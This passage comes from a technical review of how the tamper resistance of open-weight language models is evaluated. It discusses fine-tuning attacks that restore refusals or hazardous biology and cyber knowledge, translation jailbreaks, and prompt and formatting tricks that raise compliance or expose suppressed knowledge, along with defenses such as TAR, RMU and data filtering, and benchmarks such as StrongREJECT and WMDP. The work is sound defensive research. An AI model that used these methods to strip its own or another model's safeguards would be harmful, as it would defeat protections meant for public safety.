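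The length of an outside test also may not show how many steps the attack needed. In four of the ten earlier papers that O'Brien and colleagues list, no attack ran for more than 20 steps. This could be because the attacks worked quickly or because the evaluators stopped early. O'Brien and colleagues also note that their list gives the full length of each run, which can be much longer than the attack needed.

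Their own result is also a claim by the defense's developers. They filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and report that the filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. This is a lower bound from four runs, two with full-parameter fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In later experiments on related models, they found that a warm-up made the attack steadier and slightly more successful. The result is still much stronger than those for earlier defenses, but a wider search over attack settings could lower the figure.

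### Durability as a multiple of compute

A ratio can be easier to interpret than a raw cost. For refusals, evaluators can divide the cost of attacking the defended model by the cost of attacking the undefended control. This ratio is undefined when the control already has the hazardous knowledge being tested, because the control starts at the threshold and its cost is zero. Researchers have instead compared a defense's recovery cost with that of other defenses or with the cost of pretraining.

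Shilov and colleagues did the former with selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for the restricted subject, in this case biology. During pretraining, text labeled as biology can change only the reserved weights. The developer then sets those weights to zero, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of biology and leave the rest of the model intact.

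They trained a model this way on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched an ordinary model's. They ran the same fine-tuning attack on models trained on filtered data and on a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representations of restricted text toward a random direction.

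| Defense | Steps to recovery | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing gradient masking therefore took seven times as much training as undoing RMU. Including the non-biology text in each batch, the attack on gradient masking used about 5 percent as many tokens as pretraining, compared with 0.7 percent for RMU. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the original data, or about 137 million tokens, so the attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model was trained on.

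In the full curves, but not in these totals, the gradient-masking model showed less knowledge of biology than the model with the stricter filter for the first 150 steps. Both models reached parity at the same point, but a lower threshold could have favored gradient masking.

Gradient masking also made the model slightly worse at everything else, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues attacked less-trained versions of the filtered models whose general loss matched that of the gradient-masking model. In the later stages of the attack, the gradient-masking model recovered at about the same pace as the matching model with the weaker filter. Its small advantage over that filter at parity may therefore come from its lower general ability.

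In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the pretraining data instead of whole documents, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers, using the learning rate that reached parity with an unfiltered model in the fewest steps. Choosing the learning rate this way gives an envelope over learning rates at one threshold.

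For the largest model, recovery after token removal took 13 times as many tokens as recovery after RMU. When the model could still read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them, the ratio was 3. Filtering whole documents gave a ratio of 1.5. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the token-removal model, but most of that advantage disappeared within a few training steps. A model's score before an attack can therefore be a poor guide to its durability.

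The two papers report different benefits from document filtering. Filtering was 6.5 to 7 times as durable as RMU in Shilov and colleagues' experiment but only 1.5 times as durable in Rathi and Radford's. The models, subjects, filters and RMU settings all differed, and any of these could have contributed to the gap. A ratio such as "seven times as durable as RMU" is therefore useful within one experiment but doesn't carry over to another.

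Rathi and Radford's most striking number, a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, measures something else. They took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If C is the computing power used in training each model, the slowdown is

C (filtered) / C (unfiltered, same medical loss).

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold. Slowdown measures how little medicine the models learned in pretraining, not how much computing power an attacker would need, because an attacker can train on medical papers alone without repeating the rest of pretraining. The slowdown from token removal was more than 200 times that from document filtering,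 but recovery took about nine times as many tokens.

The amount of fine-tuning an attack needs, as a share of pretraining, also depends on the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that this share was smaller for larger models, whichever defense they had, and that it fell fastest with size for RMU. Shilov and colleagues' figure of 5 percent comes from a model with 254 million parameters, and the share would probably be smaller for a model large enough to be dangerous.

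## Measuring the hazardous capability that comes back

Each point on a recovery curve is a test score, so the curve is only as valid as the test. Tampering can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests or better able to answer them, and a test that measures only one of these can miss a large change in the other.

OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI tuned a copy to stop refusing and to do well at biology, the copy beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

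If a model complies with a fraction *w* of harmful requests, and a fraction *a* of the resulting answers are useful, it gives useful help with a fraction *w* × *a* of those requests. A model with *w* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.8 gives useful help with 8 percent of them, as does a model with *w* = 1 and *a* = 0.08. An attack that only removes refusals raises the first model's rate to 80 percent but leaves the second's at 8 percent.

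### Scoring compliance

The simplest way to score compliance is to search each answer for refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if there are none, but then gibberish also counts as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43 percent of the time. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

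Their alternative is StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 score that TamperBench uses. A language model reads the request and the answer, and decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It also rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625.

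Souly and colleagues checked the scores by hiring five people to rate 1,361 answers and treating the median rating as correct. The table shows how far the scores from four automated methods were from the human ratings, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Scoring method | Average bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers that people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
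| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned grader | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 |
| StrongREJECT, large model with written instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by almost half the scale. StrongREJECT was much more accurate, partly because roughly three-quarters of the answers were harmless and therefore easy to score. A successfully tampered model rarely refuses, so the last column better indicates how far off a single score may be in a tamper-resistance test.

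The choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and put them to three open-weight models. The attack succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by the refusal-phrase method, but only 2.7 percent according to a grader that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They didn't check their grader against human ratings, so the 2.7 percent is uncertain, but the 96.0 percent is clearly far too high.

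StrongREJECT mainly tests whether a model is willing to answer harmful requests. Its 313 requests cover six kinds of content that the major providers all prohibit, such as disinformation and illegal goods. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in less than an hour. A high score after an attack therefore shows that the refusals are gone, but not that the model can help with anything difficult.

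A convincing answer can also be wrong. A model with Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* defense, which plants mistakes in the model's answers, could score well on StrongREJECT and still be of little use to an attacker.

With 313 requests, the margin of error at 90 percent confidence is at most

1.64 × √(0.25 / 313) = 0.046.

The uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores can reach 0.065 if their errors are independent, so a gap of 0.03 between a defended model and its control is weak evidence that the defense helped.

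### WMDP as a test of knowledge

WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge, is a proxy by design, because Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did not want to publish a list of dangerous facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* separates general science, which a model should keep, from truly hazardous information, which nobody should publish. Its questions come from the area in between and cover precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous information. Specialists wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

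The dataset's paper gives a total of 4,157 questions, but the public version has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The public version has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

In the standard test, the evaluator gives the model a question with four options and compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The evaluator takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer.

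A model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest will have an accuracy of

k + (1 − k) / 4,

so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. By this formula, the original Llama model's 71 percent on biosecurity means it knew about 61 percent of the answers, and TAR's average of 35.2 percent after attack means it knew about 14 percent. The formula assumes that guesses are blind.

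Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, they used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Each of the two models they tested was about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

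This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same type. But the withheld questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same project, so the check doesn't show that either set predicts what someone could do with the model's help.

### When compliance falls but knowledge stays

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) measured both compliance and knowledge. Its method trains a model to predict hazardous cybersecurity text poorly, while blocking changes that would affect how the model processes harmless questions on similar subjects.

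Before this treatment, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B complied with 93 of 519 hazardous requests (17.9 percent). Afterwards it complied with eight (1.5 percent), a relative fall of 91.4 percent. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions hardly changed, from 49.3 to 48.0 percent.

That small drop may not even be real. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 1.1 percentage points here. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points, more than the drop of 1.3. The same questions appear in both tests, which makes the comparison more precise. If 199 answers, a tenth of the total, changed from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. The drop would then be just under two standard errors, which is still inconclusive. Evaluators who publish the answer to each question make it possible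 to do this calculation properly.

The paper's main comparison puts Qwen3.5-4B's compliance somewhat higher, and also covers three other models.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% | 3.9% | 49.3% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% | 23.3% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 28.1% |
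| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% | 99.6% | 42.7% | 42.1% |

Even before treatment, the most knowledgeable model was also the least compliant. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before treatment, and the treatment did not make it refuse more. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general ability also fell sharply. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models toward refusing and does not erase the facts.

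The paper's tampering test shows what can go wrong when an evaluator measures accuracy but not compliance. Ronchetti fine-tuned the treated Qwen3.5-4B on new hazardous text for 100 steps and found no recovery in WMDP-Cyber accuracy. But the treatment had lowered accuracy by only about one point, so there was almost nothing to recover, as the paper acknowledges. Compliance had fallen a lot, and the test didn't measure whether it came back.

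### How the format changes the score

Qi and colleagues found a larger problem with WMDP scores in TAR's first biosecurity checkpoint. In the standard format, this model scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. They then put the same questions inside Llama 3's chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message.

The model now mostly answered in sentences that didn't begin with an option letter, so comparing the probabilities of the four letters was no longer a fair test. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human reviewers separately identify the option each answer chose. Accuracy was above 45 percent by both methods, although the model's weights had not changed.

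TAR's second checkpoint showed no such jump, so a defense can pass this check. It takes very little effort to run, and evaluators should do it before any tampering. Otherwise, they may credit an attack with recovering knowledge that the untampered model would have revealed in an ordinary chat.

Answers in the wrong form cause a related problem. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports three different accuracies on the same biosecurity questions for one model that had undergone unlearning with RMU.

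| Scoring rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count invalid answers as wrong | 14.3% |
| Take the most probable letter for every question | 30.2% |
| Count only the valid answers | 38.7% |

The model gave a valid answer to only 37 percent of the questions. On the rest, the answer letter it assigned the highest probability was correct 25.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The middle figure combines both groups.

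None of the three figures is right for every purpose. In the lowest, a failure to follow instructions counts as a lack of knowledge, so fine-tuning could raise it just by teaching the model to reply with a letter. The highest may overstate what the model knows, because the model may have given valid answers mainly to the questions it knew. Reporting the share of valid answers alongside the accuracy lets readers see how much the scoring rule matters.

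Compliance scores also depend on the prompt. When Ronchetti put a harmless question and answer before each hazardous request, the treated Qwen3.5-4B's compliance rate rose from 1.5 to 15.8 percent.

### Shortcuts and fill-in questions

A model can often score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option answers 46 percent of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. They also gave three language models the options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time.

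All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 180 questions, so the models probably used similar clues. Some of those clues may be real knowledge, since a model may recognize that only one option is true.

The 46 percent is close to what TAR's first checkpoint scored in the chat format. So some of that model's extra 20 points could come from test-taking habits, but its total score isn't enough to determine how many.

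O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a harder test. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent on the full set and 43.2 percent on the harder test. A model trained on strictly filtered data scored 39.9 and 34.7 percent. The apparent benefit of filtering shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 8.5.

The harder set still allows shortcuts. The published totals imply that the three models would get between 27 and 34 percent of it right without seeing the questions. A model outside the original three might do better, because O'Brien and colleagues used those three to choose which questions to remove.

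Fill-in questions take the options away. The model sees only the question, and the evaluator calculates how probable it finds the text of each possible answer:

score(answer) = (1/n) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n stops short answers from winning because they are short. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score, so blind guessing still gives 25 percent, but the model can't compare the options with each other. O'Brien and colleagues could use 1,076 of the biosecurity questions this way, after dropping ones that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

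The results depended on the question format. The filtered models scored above chance on multiple-choice questions but at chance on fill-in questions. Attacks that altered these models' activations were surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but failed on fill-in questions, perhaps because the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The format also affected which defense looked better. Filtering did slightly worse on the multiple-choice test and slightly better on the fill-in test than circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's representations of hazardous text.

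In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology. This often raised the models' test scores, though the researchers had expected it to lower them. They suspect that the false text still made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

Fill-in scores can err in the other direction by underestimating what a model has learned. The model may assign probability to other correct wordings, which lowers the probability of the official answer. Using both formats is therefore more informative than using either alone.

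*DETER*, a November 2026 study of a defense applied during pretraining, also leaves out the wrong answers and reports the average loss on the correct answer. This measure has no guessing level, so it can register small gains in knowledge that don't yet change which answer the model prefers. For example, if the loss falls by 0.5 per token, the model assigns each token of the correct answer about 1.65 times as much probability on average. But the loss is hard to interpret without a comparison model, and comparing models that divide text into different tokens requires a correction. Multiple-choice accuracy remains common. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, also from November 2026, uses it to measure forgetting on WMDP.

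### What short questions leave out

Both formats test one fact at a time. An attacker has to carry out a long series of steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step plan only

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent

of the time. A model at 85 percent per step would finish 4 percent of the time. Small differences in accuracy can therefore correspond to large differences in practical ability, although a model that notices and fixes its errors would do much better than this.

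Short questions also don't measure tacit skill, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn by doing and seldom write down. A model may correctly state what a procedure is for but fail to identify why the procedure went wrong. WMDP's questions are text only, so they don't test whether a model can interpret an image of a failed experiment.

Testing a model without tools can also make it look safer than it is. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. Their filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so a search tool could make up for some of the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. They add that an attacker who can find the right document might not need the model.

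### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

The fullest capability test of a tampered open-weight model is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. To find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model, OpenAI tuned separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It assumed the attacker had expert staff, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

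For biology, OpenAI used four tests of its own and four from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The tests covered tacit knowledge, errors in laboratory protocols and long-form questions about threats. OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of its closed-weight o3 without refusals.

The tuned model beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three tests. It performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though its lead was often small or nonexistent, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

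For cybersecurity, OpenAI used five simulated networks and hacking puzzles from public competitions. Tuning improved the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well as the tuned model on every test. No model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so tuning had no refusals to remove.

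A score like this depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The study found that a tampered gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3 and added little to what other open-weight models offered. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but the study was not meant to determine the overall level of risk.

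OpenAI didn't tune the other open-weight models or give them all the same tools, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But it may also have underestimated gpt-oss's own ceiling, since it acknowledges that its training data was limited and that better tools might have brought out more ability. Most of the tests were also harmless proxies, though harder and more varied than WMDP.

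OpenAI also points out that comparing each new model with existing ones can let the total danger keep rising, because every release can pass if it is only slightly more capable than the last. The models used for comparison in this study are already old. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated network attack, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

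### Whether proxy scores predict real help

OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk depends on what people can do with a model. The model must give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Researchers call this uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

A WMDP score estimates neither of these probabilities. To measure them, researchers have to give people a practical task and compare those who have a model with those who don't.

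*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. At about the same time, the tuned gpt-oss outscored experts on written questions about biological threats. A model's high scores on written tests are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether it will help novices succeed in the laboratory.

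The trial doesn't show that uplift is zero. A study of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Novices may also be least able to use good advice, so the result may not hold for people with laboratory training.

Proxies are more reliable for judging whether a defense works than for estimating harm. If the same attack raises one model's WMDP score from 25 to 70 percent and another's only to 30 percent, the second model's defense resisted that attack better, regardless of how much the knowledge would help someone in a laboratory. Scores are also more closely linked to harm in cybersecurity, where a model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself and a simulated network tests much of what a real attack would require.

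## Measuring the ordinary capability that remains

An evaluator measures general capability before the attack to see how much the defense degrades the model for ordinary users, who are affected even if no one attacks it. The evaluator measures it again after the attack to see whether the attacker has a working model.

### What TAR cost

Tamirisa and colleagues measured how much TAR reduced a model's ordinary capability using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each version of TAR, they left out the subjects related to the knowledge that version was meant to restrict.

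| Restricted area | MMLU without defense | MMLU with TAR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 7.5 points |

The average loss is 10.6 points, which is larger than it looks because guessing alone earns 25 percent. In biosecurity, the model's score fell from 42.3 points above guessing to 29.7, a loss of about 30 percent. The four other unlearning methods in the comparison lowered scores by only about two points each, but gave much less protection.

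Developers can choose how much general capability to give up for tamper resistance. In TAR's training objective, the weight λ₁ sets how much resistance counts. Raising it from 1 to 4, the value used in the final version, lowered the biosecurity model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 54.7 percent and its average accuracy on hazardous questions after attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent. One defense can look stronger than another only because its developers accepted a larger loss of capability, so the fairest comparisons are between defenses with similar general capability.

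The loss was larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Hossain and colleagues found that the public TAR model scored about 0.18 and the undefended model about 0.45. But TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score after attack by 0.12.

Part of that drop came from the format of the answers. In 22 percent of its responses, the TAR model gave no option letter, typically writing out the text of an option instead, and the automatic scorer marked these responses wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of the drop to this problem, but when they had a language model grade the answers by content, the score rose by only six points, to 24 percent. By either estimate, most of the drop came from wrong answers.

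Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's writing. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of benchmarks on TAR's second biosecurity checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Task | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose an answer | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| BBH | Solve varied reasoning problems | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| MATH | Solve difficult math problems | 20.4% | 4.2% |
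| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |

The evaluators scored MMLU by checking only which option letter the model gave the highest probability. The other four tests required the model to write out a solution, and it often wrote nonsense. Running only MMLU would have shown an 11-point loss but not the near-total loss of grade-school math ability.

These scores are already the higher of two for each benchmark, because Qi and colleagues ran every test with and without a marker that signals the start of a text. With the marker, the TAR model's scores on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K fell to almost zero, while the undefended model's scores on the five benchmarks changed by at most 3.5 points. In conversation, the TAR model did better with the marker, so no single format was best for every test.

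Measuring a capability loss also requires a control, because the defense may not be the cause. CTRL, a defense that trains a model on rewritten answers, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score to about 0.08. Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the same mix of data without the rewriting, and it scored 0.03. The damage therefore seems to come from the data or the training settings rather than from the rewriting. Better settings can also reduce the loss. Tuning Booster, another defense, reduced its capability loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14 points to 8.

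### Harmless questions about biology

Safeguards often damage a model's ability in subjects close to the restricted one, and TAR's MMLU scores excluded those subjects. Qi and colleagues tested for this damage with 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", which they confirmed would not help anyone build a weapon. TAR's second checkpoint often answered with strings of unrelated words and fragments of code. TAR trains the model to produce nonsense about restricted material rather than refuse, so a harmless question that triggers the safeguard also gets nonsense.

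The researchers measured the problem with perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 16 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. According to GPT-2, a small older model, the undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8. The figure was 5.0 for TAR's first checkpoint and 16.4 for its second. Across four prompt formats, the second checkpoint ranged from 16.4 to 91.6, and the undefended model from 3.4 to 6.0.

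Perplexity detects garbled text, but fluent false answers and repetitive answers can also have low perplexity. In one format, the first checkpoint had a perplexity of 2.4, compared with 5.8 for the undefended model, but this does not mean its answers were better. Grading the answers for correctness would be a stronger test.

The second checkpoint probably did worse because its developers had removed the stray biology text from the retain set, including the examples that had kept the model able to answer harmless biology questions. Evaluators should therefore report a separate score for closely related subjects, even though harmless and hazardous biology are hard to separate.

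TAR also weakened another safeguard, the model's refusal of harmful requests. The second checkpoint complied with 32.2 percent of the harmful instructions in the SORRY-Bench test, compared with 22.2 percent for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost some of the effects of its refusal training.

People who download open-weight models often want to adapt them, so a defense that blocks harmless fine-tuning has a further drawback. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, and its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. This is encouraging, but they tested only one harmless subject, at a tenth of the learning rate they used in many of their attacks.

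### The 10 percent rule

TamperBench counts an attack as successful only if the tampered model keeps at least 90 percent of its earlier MMLU-Pro score:

U(θ_G′) ≥ 0.9 · U(θ_G),

where U is the score, θ_G is the released model and θ_G′ is the tampered one.

The results for Qwen3-8B show why the rule is useful. When Hossain and colleagues picked the full-parameter attack that made the model most harmful, regardless of how much capability it lost, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct, so an attack can raise a model's StrongREJECT score by training it to sound like a willing expert while destroying much of its knowledge. Format errors are unlikely to explain many of the drops in MMLU-Pro scores, because grading answers by content made no meaningful difference to the results the researchers checked, except for the TAR model.

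The 10 percent limit is a convention. Suppose one attack reaches a harmfulness score of 0.70 and reduces the model's general ability by 5 percent, while another reaches 0.85 and reduces it by 15 percent. The evaluator would report 0.70 with a 10 percent limit and 0.85 with a 20 percent limit. In TamperBench, raising the limit to 20 percent increased the harmfulness scores further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the looser limit, since the worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models even at 10 percent.

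The rule compares the tampered model with the defended one, so it is less meaningful when the defense has already damaged the model. A tampered TAR model can pass with an MMLU-Pro score of 16.2 percent, which would disqualify any attack on the undefended model. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models with scores of 7 to 9 percent, slightly worse than guessing among ten options. These models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 after malicious attacks, but they had little general ability left to preserve.

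Comparing every tampered model with the undefended control would create the opposite problem. Hardly any attack on the TAR model could then count as successful, and the damage TAR did before the attack would count in TAR's favor. Publishing the actual scores of all three models (undefended, defended and tampered) lets readers see how much damage came from the defense and how much from the attack.

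### Defenses that break the model under attack

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed, the attacked model usually did poorly on general questions too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's responsibility.

A side experiment also suggests this. A version of TAR without its initial unlearning step answered 47.3 percent of hazardous biology questions correctly before any attack, but only 35.5 percent on average afterwards. The attacks fine-tuned the model mostly on biology text, which should not make it worse at biology, so they probably damaged it.

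Their argument is reasonable from a security standpoint, because an attacker who ends up with a broken model has failed. But the attacker can start again from a clean copy with gentler settings, so the defense holds only if every effective attack breaks the model. This kind of protection may also make fine-tuning harder for ordinary users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a TAR model for harmless purposes would have to keep restricted material out of their data, or the model could perform poorly.

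Some defenses are designed to cause this collapse. The method in *CTRAP* (2025) trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning gradually destroys its general language ability, until it answers every prompt with the word "error". *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduced SEAM, describes "gradient traps" that cause a similar loss of performance. An evaluator of these defenses therefore has to search for attacks that remove the safeguard without causing the collapse.

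TamperBench did this for SDD, another defense of the same type. In a small replication, Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning an SDD model on 50 or 100 harmful examples reduced its general ability, as its designers intended. In the full sweeps, which excluded attacks that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 percent, SDD hardly helped. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended control's. An attacker who tried enough settings could therefore avoid a large loss of general ability.

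The timing of a collapse also matters, because an attacker can keep a copy of the model from before the collapse. Testing capability throughout the attack, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do, would show whether such a copy exists.

### Whether one benchmark is enough

TamperBench uses only MMLU-Pro for its utility rule. To support this choice, Hossain and colleagues examined 48 combinations of six models and eight attacks. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10 percent in 28 of them. Scores on each of four other tests, covering instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming, also fell by at least 10 percent in 22 to 25 of those 28 cases (79 to 89 percent), depending on the test.

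This is good evidence that a large drop in MMLU-Pro means general damage. The rule also depends on a steady MMLU-Pro score meaning that the model is still good at other things. The 79 to 89 percent figure is not evidence for that, because it leaves out the 20 cases in which MMLU-Pro stayed steady. A tampered model might still choose the right option but be unable to write a working program. TAR's checkpoint showed a similar split, keeping most of its MMLU score but losing nearly all of its ability to solve word problems.

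Across all 48 cases, changes in MMLU-Pro scores had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 with changes on most of the other capability tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests always ranked the cases in the same order. These correlations are moderate, and Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several benchmarks as the most robust option. A short programming or mathematics test would be a sensible first addition to MMLU-Pro because it requires the model to write out its answers.

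The gap is clearest in biology. Changes in scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, did not correlate with changes in MMLU-Pro scores. This may be because small models have little knowledge of laboratory work to lose. A steady MMLU-Pro score is not evidence that a tampered model can still give the help with biology research that an attacker interested in biological weapons would need.

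### Attackers who need only one skill

A utility rule can also make a model look safer than it is. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including philosophy and engineering, and someone who wants help with malware doesn't need most of them. If fine-tuning makes a model excellent at helping with malware but poor at everything else, the rule excludes the attack. Hossain and colleagues concede that preserving general ability may not be necessary for every successful attack. They defend the rule mainly as a way to exclude models that score high on the harmfulness test without being dangerous.

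The attacker also still has the original model, and can use it to plan, write ordinary code and check arithmetic, and use the tampered copy only for requests that the original refuses. Damage to the copy's general ability then matters much less, if its answers on the restricted subject are correct.

On the other hand, a model that has lost two-thirds of its MMLU-Pro score will probably make mistakes in its specialty too. How much the rule is needed depends on how harm is measured. A compliance score can rise as a model breaks, so it needs a separate capability check. A test scored on correct answers partly provides this check, because a broken model falls back to guessing. With such a test, a strict requirement for general ability is more likely to hide a real danger, especially if the attacker wants a specialist model.

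Evaluators can deal with this by reporting the most harmful model both with and without the limit. If the two scores are close, the limit makes little difference. If they are far apart, as they may be when an attack specializes a model, the evaluator can test the discarded model directly on the restricted skill and have an expert or a reliable grader check its written answers for accuracy. A model that passes is dangerous even if it has lost unrelated knowledge, such as philosophy.

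## Telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

A model that does no better than chance on hazardous questions may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it in a form that the test doesn't bring out. Researchers call the first outcome removal and the second obfuscation. Both can produce the same score at release, but obfuscated knowledge is much easier to restore.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Imagine training a model twice, once on text that gives the true year and once on text that always says 1949, then applying the same unlearning method to both copies. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which text the model read. In symbols,

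I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

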